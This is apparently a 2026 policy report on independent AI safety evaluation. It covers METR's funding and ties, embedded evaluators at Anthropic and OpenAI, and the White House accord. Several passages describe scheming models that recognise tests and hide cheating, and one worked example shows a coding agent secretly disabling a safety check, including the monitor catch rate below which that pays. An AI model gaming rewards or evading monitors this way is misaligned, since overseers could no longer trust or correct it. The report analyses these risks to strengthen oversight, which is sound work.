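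The writer Kevin Bass went further, alleging that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through such foundations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify his claims. Moskovitz said his shares belong to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the organization had not received the shares.

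The indirect funding is a reason for METR to publish the size and origin of its large grants, but it is weak evidence of bias. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total, so METR could probably survive without it. What such donors would want is also unclear, since one with Anthropic shares might benefit from a lenient report, while one who gives because of fears about AI might prefer an alarming one.

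METR's personal ties to AI companies are harder to dismiss. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Kwak would expect cultural capture in this setting.

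METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Disclosure warns readers but doesn't make a reviewer less friendly with the people under review. METR should keep staff from reviewing companies they have close ties to. Gyges also suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to examine its conflicts and publish the results, which would be cheap for an organisation with $71 million in new commitments.

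In September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independent evaluators. Under these conditions, AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment or reward depends on the evaluators' findings. METR seems to meet these conditions formally. The free credits are the most doubtful item, because a company could reduce them after a harsh report even if no agreement ties the credits to METR's findings.

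METR's published conclusions are some evidence that it can resist this pressure. In its November review, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published the second conclusion. METR may still have been softer on smaller points, as it has admitted being in other reviews.

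Compared with the auditors in Gujarat, METR takes no fee from the company it reviews, but the company still chooses whether to let it in. Nobody routinely repeats METR's work inside a company. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, so money alone won't quickly fix the shortage. Donors also can't give METR a legal right to stay at a company that wants it to leave.

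## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. By mid-November, both companies had reached agreements with evaluators. No law required this, and each company chose its own evaluators and negotiated separate terms with them.

### Why evaluators want to see training

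During training, a developer periodically saves copies of a model, called checkpoints. Outside evaluators usually test only the final checkpoint, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often have little time or information. Apollo Research argues that such tests will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that if a deceptive model can recognise tests, it could appear benign to evaluators and act differently once people use it. More tests of the finished model won't help much if it recognises those too.

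Apollo's alternative is a "training-run assessment", in which the evaluator studies the later stages of training. This includes the checkpoints, the tasks the model practised on, the rewards it received, the records of its attempts, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose an early checkpoint often cheated on its tasks and the final model doesn't appear to. The developer may have stopped rewarding the cheating, or it may have penalised only the cheating it noticed, so that the model learned to hide the rest. Models from either process could look the same in a final test, but the training records might show which one happened.

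Apollo wants to carry out these assessments itself, so it benefits if developers accept the argument. The argument is still good, and it also applies to internal deployment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the company's decisions about building and deploying models, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Someone who tests only a finished model can't find out, for example, whether managers overruled the safety team a month earlier.

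### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. According to Reuters, he said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

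Both promises left key terms undefined. "Employee-like access" means little until the company says which employees it has in mind, because someone on the safety team may be able to read training records that a new employee in sales cannot. "Editorial independence" could rule out a company veto and still allow the company to remove facts it considers confidential. OpenAI's fuller position was that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, that assessors should control their findings, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

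The Straits Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. Such concentration is a real danger because very few organisations can do the work. If two or three evaluators reviewed every frontier developer, they would probably share some blind spots, and each would lose a large part of its work if it fell out with one company.

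### Five conditions from the evaluators

On 18 September, evaluators and researchers published their own terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI models. The letter, which had more than 200 signatories by mid-October, sets five minimum conditions:

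- **Independence.** Evaluators have full editorial control, and they disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier developers don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- **Different viewpoints.** Each developer embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks. It lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its own employees.
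- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Developers don't punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. The protection covers retaliatory lawsuits, and funding arrangements give evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
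- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

The fifth condition specifies which employee the promise of access should refer to. It is also practical because the company has already decided what its own risk assessors need to see.

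The third condition is harder to apply because it allows redactions for intellectual property. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training technique might be a trade secret and also the reason a model has started to deceive people. The letter limits redactions to "critical interests", but an evaluator and a company could disagree about what is critical, and the letter doesn't name anyone to settle the disagreement. An arbitrator with access to the confidential material would help.

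The Forum wants conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. It gives the example of AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for outside evaluations, and cites early adoption by METR in its *Frontier Risk Report*, by Transluce in an evaluation concerning mental health, and by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Common terms could strengthen evaluators' position, since a company can otherwise reject an evaluator who demands freedom to publish and hire one who doesn't. But developers don't have to accept these terms, and METR accepted weaker ones from OpenAI a month after the *Frontier Risk Report*.

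Many signatories work for organisations that would gain from more demand for evaluation, and the first condition would exclude some large competitors. The signatories also include academics with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter presents embedded evaluation as a supplement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a replacement.

### How to test a developer's safety claim

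An evaluator with access to a whole company could spend months reading records without reaching a conclusion. Apollo's plan for its work at OpenAI is to test particular safety claims one by one. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the companies' announcements at length, Apollo will assess four claims in two stages:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against its developer's intentions.
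- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, the developer could detect that reasoning.

In a hypothetical example of the first claim, a developer trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. On one type of task, the agent succeeds 60% of the time if it works honestly and 95% of the time if it secretly disables a safety check. A monitor looks for disabled checks and cancels the reward whenever it finds one.

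Call the monitor's chance of catching the agent p, and count each success as a reward of 1. Honest work earns 0.60 on average, and disabling the check earns 0.95 × (1 − p). Training therefore favours disabling the check if

0.95 × (1 − p) > 0.60

which is true whenever p is below about 37%. With a monitor that catches 30% of cases, the agent earns 0.665 by disabling the check, so the developer's claim is false for this task. With one that catches 50%, it earns only 0.475, and training favours honest work.

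An evaluator could first read the reward rules and look for tasks where subversion might earn more reward. It could then estimate p, the chance that the monitor catches an attempt, by checking a sample of the agent's attempts by hand and comparing the results with the monitor's alerts. Next, it could compare checkpoints. If the share of attempts that disabled the check rose from 1% to 8% during training, the incentive was probably having an effect. Finally, it could find out how the developer responded. A better monitor might have stopped the behaviour, or the agent might have found ways to disable the check that the new monitor missed. If the agent did find such ways, p would be high for the old method and close to zero for the new one.

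Finding nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the evaluator reads 3,000 attempts chosen at random and sees no subversion. If one attempt in 1,000 involved subversion, a sample this large would miss it only about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but in a training run with ten million attempts, that still allows for almost 10,000 cases. The evaluator should therefore also search directly for suspicious attempts. It should also draw the random sample itself.

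For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints, "relevant" training data, records of how it intervened in training, and behaviour its monitors flagged. How much Apollo can assess will depend heavily on who decides what is relevant. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, had gaps. Apollo has said its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should at least be able to see where similar gaps remain.

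The claims also depend on one another, so Apollo should avoid giving each a separate pass or fail. If the fourth is false and a model can hide its reasoning, a lack of known attempts during internal use only weakly supports the third.

This method works well for making a developer's argument precise, but it could miss dangers that none of the four claims covers. It also doesn't show whether managers follow the company's safety rules. Embedded evaluators need some time to investigate without a particular claim in mind.

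### Accenture as Anthropic's first choice

On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will evaluate models, test their safeguards, try to provoke bad behaviour and assess whether models act as intended. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" but said many details were still unsettled, including what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

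Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other AI developers, and that Anthropic expects developers to have several evaluators at once.

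Anthropic currently pays Accenture directly. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, as it proposed in June in its Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work is urgent. That is reasonable for a first project, since a common fund takes time to set up, but the Gujarat experiment gives a strong reason to change the arrangement later. Anthropic could start without waiting for a government by giving part of its $1 billion to an independent body that chooses the evaluators.

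Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025, the companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its models. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the product that Faculty evaluates. A damaging report could upset Anthropic and make Accenture's services harder to sell.

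This appears to break the Forum's condition against other significant commercial business and resembles Arthur Andersen's position at Enron. Anthropic's argument for Accenture is that the firm understands how businesses use AI. That knowledge could help test safeguards against realistic misuse, but someone else should judge whether Anthropic is keeping its safety promises.

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only "if people can trust what they report". Separating Faculty's pay and management from Accenture's Claude business would help earn that trust, though Accenture would still own both.

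### Negotiating what evaluators may publish

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its account relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

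The companies were also discussing precautions, including having employees observe the embedded teams and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The second precaution is sensible for individuals, who can't easily forget one company's training method when they move to a competitor. It would be too strict for whole organisations, because there are so few capable evaluators. Constant observation would do more harm, because an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator that a manager ignored a warning if another employee is in the room. The company could record which files evaluators open to protect its secrets, and leave their interviews private.

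Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that returning evaluators controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

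These replies are compatible with much of what the sources described. A company that can't approve a report may still control part of it by defining confidential information broadly. Reuters saw one existing contract that let a company forbid an evaluator from publishing such information. Under that kind of contract, the definition of "confidential" may matter more than any promise of editorial independence.

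Commercial pressure will make it harder to agree on the definition. Both companies were seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars and might soon go public, so a bad finding could be very expensive. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who also signed the Forum's letter, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know, explicitly or implicitly, "that it comes at a cost".

### METR moves into Anthropic

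A week after reportedly softening its position, Anthropic announced much stronger terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They make up about a sixth of METR's staff. In September, Anthropic had expected METR to fund such work itself.

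Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. That encouragement could be as valuable as the laptops, because outsiders often don't know which documents to ask for.

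Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits. METR can do most of its work without knowing the architecture, but there could be exceptions. For example, if a new design let a model do more reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read its written reasoning would become less useful. METR should at least be able to ask whether a design change has weakened monitoring, and to say publicly if Anthropic refuses to answer.

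The agreement is the highest of three tiers. At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get access close to an employee's.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced it. As a first-tier evaluator, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic was also talking to other organizations, including Hugging Face. It said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty had apparently not yet received the full access that Anthropic described in September.

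The tiers allow a new evaluator to start work before the company fully trusts it. However, they give first-tier evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio could lose that opportunity by writing something harsh. Anthropic would do better to give every evaluator the second tier's publication rights and vary only the access, since a new evaluator that sees less confidential material has less to leak.

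Anthropic compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can still end the arrangement, so guaranteeing METR's access for several years would make the comparison more accurate.

The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. The Anthropic agreement covers much of this and shows that a company with valuable secrets can accept such terms. OpenAI's agreements a month later looked weaker by comparison.

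### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators in October when it fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said the three had violated "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying it was committed to embedding assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

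Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. His job therefore involved giving outsiders sensitive information, and a disagreement about what he could share would not be surprising. Nobody has published enough about the three cases to show whether the employees broke a clear rule, or whether OpenAI would have treated the same conduct differently if it hadn't involved evaluators.

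Balesni later wrote that, in his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access. His account suggests that the promise had little influence on the people drafting the contracts, although he is not a neutral witness.

The dismissals could damage embedded evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less than the rules allow. The evaluator may then hear only what the company's official contacts are comfortable saying.

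In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it doesn't ask for the same protection for employees who talk to them. The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 doesn't mention such conversations either. Contracts for embedded evaluation should state what employees may share and protect anyone who answers an evaluator's question in good faith. If OpenAI had written such a rule beforehand, it would be easier to tell whether these three employees broke it.

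### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Depending on the evaluation, that access could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

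The four agreements differ considerably:

| | Scope | Duration | Staff contact | Redaction | Reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Four months, with a team of six | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Two public reports |
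| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No length reported | None listed for the first assessment | Confidential information | Public findings |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers chosen by OpenAI | Confidential information and all results about internal-only models | Public findings on other models |
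| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and debug training | No length reported | OpenAI researchers are the main audience | Confidential information | Mainly internal, with some public findings |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

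Transluce's restriction is the most serious in the table. Transluce's first assessment covers unreleased models, but it can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though those are the models the public has most reason to ask about after the Hugging Face break-in.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds evidence in the logs, but otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

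The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer might be mistaken. Apollo can also put some pressure on the company by reporting a refusal, because readers may assume that OpenAI had something to hide. But they can infer this only if they know roughly what Apollo asked. They would learn that from "OpenAI declined to confirm whether its monitoring had been interrupted", but not from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement".

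Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an independent review. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. That may prevent more harm than a public report, but Goodfire shouldn't count as an outside check on OpenAI. According to The Information, as cited by thezvi, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, although a possible future sale would still give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

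### How close this comes to an employee's access

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff exchange messages.

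Access to Slack matters because a formal safety document usually records what a team finally agreed on, while the messages may show that someone objected or that the team ran out of time for a test. The messages also contain gossip, personal matters and trade secrets, so OpenAI has a reason to hesitate before sharing them. It could give evaluators access to the channels its own risk assessors use and leave out private conversations.

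Mother Jones objected that, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Some screening is necessary, since a company has to know who enters its building. Letting the company choose the interviewees is harder to defend, because an evaluator most needs to hear from employees the company would not choose.

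According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the largest omission. Outsiders can sometimes test a released model, but only someone inside the company can see whether it delayed an internal deployment when its rules required it. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

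OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

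The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they are narrower than Altman promised or why OpenAI offered METR less than Anthropic had a month earlier. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so it is too early to be sure of that. A better test will be whether the next agreements include access to Slack, unrestricted interviews and a review of OpenAI's compliance with its own rules.

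The agreements are still worth having because assessors will see training records that outsiders have rarely been able to examine, and OpenAI has agreed not to remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. Most of the criticism would no longer be convincing if OpenAI called the arrangement a pilot for narrow technical assessments.

### Access without agreed methods

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises another objection. An evaluator might have access to everything an employee can see and still not know how to draw a reliable conclusion from it. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that evaluation science is far from ensuring that models always behave as people intend.

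Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem gets worse as evaluators move from a single model to a system, and then to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Embedded evaluators are moving in this direction, since they want to assess models, monitoring and staff decisions together.

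More access can also increase disagreement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly depending on how METR counted cheating. Evaluators inside a company would have many more such choices to make, including which records to sample and what counts as subversion. The company could then choose the evaluator whose methods tend to produce the most reassuring answer, without interfering in any report.

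One remedy is for evaluators to publish, before they start, what they will examine and which results would count against the developer's claim. They should also measure how well their methods work. In the coding example, the evaluator read 3,000 attempts, found no subversion and concluded that the rate was probably below one in 1,000. This assumed that it would recognise every case. To test that assumption, someone else could plant 50 artificial cases among the records. If the evaluator found only five, it would be catching about one in ten, and the real rate could be close to one in 100. A run of ten million attempts could then contain almost 100,000 cases of subversion.

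Planted cases may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so even this check isn't conclusive. A second evaluator should analyse the same records independently. OpenAI already has Apollo and METR working on related questions, and it could give both the same training records and let them publish any differences in their findings.

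## The White House accord and the sources of policy advice

Frontier developers also advise governments on how to regulate AI. They know the technology best, but they may gain from weak rules, or from strict ones that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Other advisers have interests too. Evaluators benefit when a law requires evaluation, academics may hope for research money or a job at a developer, and advocacy groups depend on donors. Officials should know about these interests when advisers disagree, although having an interest doesn't make anyone's advice wrong.

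The White House has left much of the standard-setting to AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### What the six companies promised

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with the American government. The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail:

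- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

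The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

For now the accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might still face legal trouble, because the FTC can act against deceptive claims.

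The third layer has the same weakness as Gujarat's audits before the reform, because each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard points out that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government, so a company could keep a bad report private.

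The fourth layer has some promise because a director who has received an auditor's warning can't later claim ignorance, and shareholders may be able to sue directors who ignored it. In 2021, a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors for failing to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX. But shareholders sue over harm to the company, which may be much smaller than the harm to the public. An independent committee may also have little power at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

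Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord with Trump's June order, which set up voluntary government testing before release. According to the law firm, the White House apparently moved in the opposite direction in September, towards self-policing. The accord and the order could work together if the companies gave the auditors' reports to the government's testers, but the accord has no provision for this.

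### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
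- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the Force has no statutory authority, but its members have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, so he is overseeing an inquiry into companies whose cooperation the Force needs. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. His experience may help him understand the industry, but people who study cultural capture worry about this sort of background.

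Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The Force quickly responded by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Clayton later said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Without a legal basis for the instruction, a company that ignored it would face mainly political consequences, though after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, those might be enough to make companies comply.

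The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for its work, which would end in mid-February 2027. The Force also decided to develop a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the Force planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and that the White House's account mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

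The Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Trump's appointments to PCAST in March 2026 included Zuckerberg, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Companies that signed the accord may therefore help produce the government's main assessment of the risks they create. PCAST could reduce this conflict of interest by letting members from those companies give evidence but not help write the conclusions.

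Some of the Force's leaders have said they don't want to rely on the companies' word. Kupor suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. His suggestion would correct a large gap in the accord, but officials would need to see the auditors' evidence as well as their reports, and would need technical staff to examine it. CAISSI has such staff but has had little influence on recent decisions.

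The Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force in November to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and people or companies engaged in fraud. Its focus is mostly on protecting American AI from misuse, and less on whether a developer's own safety controls work.

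On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines under the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives these dates:

| Date | What each company should have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for introducing its internal controls |
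| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls and, if possible, held a board committee meeting to review its compliance |

In a report on the meeting quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), Semafor still calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting gave it more weight. Deadlines help because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

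The order of the deadlines is odd, though. Companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check them against. The board committees may also meet before the auditors have had time to find anything. Each company could meet the deadlines by signing a contract, writing a document and holding a meeting, so a deadline for the first completed audit would be a better test.

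Trump told the Force to engage with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers, as well as AI companies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the same groups. In October the Force said it would also consult civil liberties advocates. But the accounts of the December meeting mention only officials and companies, and "engagement" could mean anything from joining the negotiations to a single phone call. Ayres and Braithwaite's public interest group would have seen the officials' information and taken part in the negotiations.

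At the meeting, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be correct, but the companies that made the discoveries have an interest in reassuring the public, and so does a government that opposes new rules. Agreement from an independent cryptographer who had seen the evidence could have made the statement more credible.

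### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The six signatories agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, and stressed the need for standards to audit their internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Much of the accord's content may therefore be written at the Forum.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Two signatories, Nvidia and xAI, were not members then. Unless they have joined since, they will be coordinating through an association that belongs partly to their competitors.

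In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If one company discovers a way of phrasing requests that defeats its safety filter, the others can try it on their own models and fix the problem before criminals find it. Companies would be much less willing to share such discoveries if they had to publish them immediately.

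The Forum also publishes technical reports, including the 2025 report on third-party assessments. Officials can learn from these what the members agree on, but not which member objected to a stricter recommendation, or whether the group dropped an idea because it was unsafe or because it was expensive. Outsiders also can't see the confidential warnings, so they can't tell how often companies share them or whether the recipients act on them.

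That secrecy is reasonable for unfixed vulnerabilities but harder to justify for the audit standards the accord calls for. The Forum could publish drafts of the standards, invite comments and explain why it rejected any comments. It could also send vulnerability warnings to CAISSI and UK AISI, and publish a yearly count of them.

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has discussed a more formal role for industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) summarises his account, in which Clayton might allow industry leaders to create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation would have the expertise to write detailed standards, but whether they were strict would depend a lot on whether the government could reject them.

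### Evidence of industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied industry influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States and counted the channels of influence that came up:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
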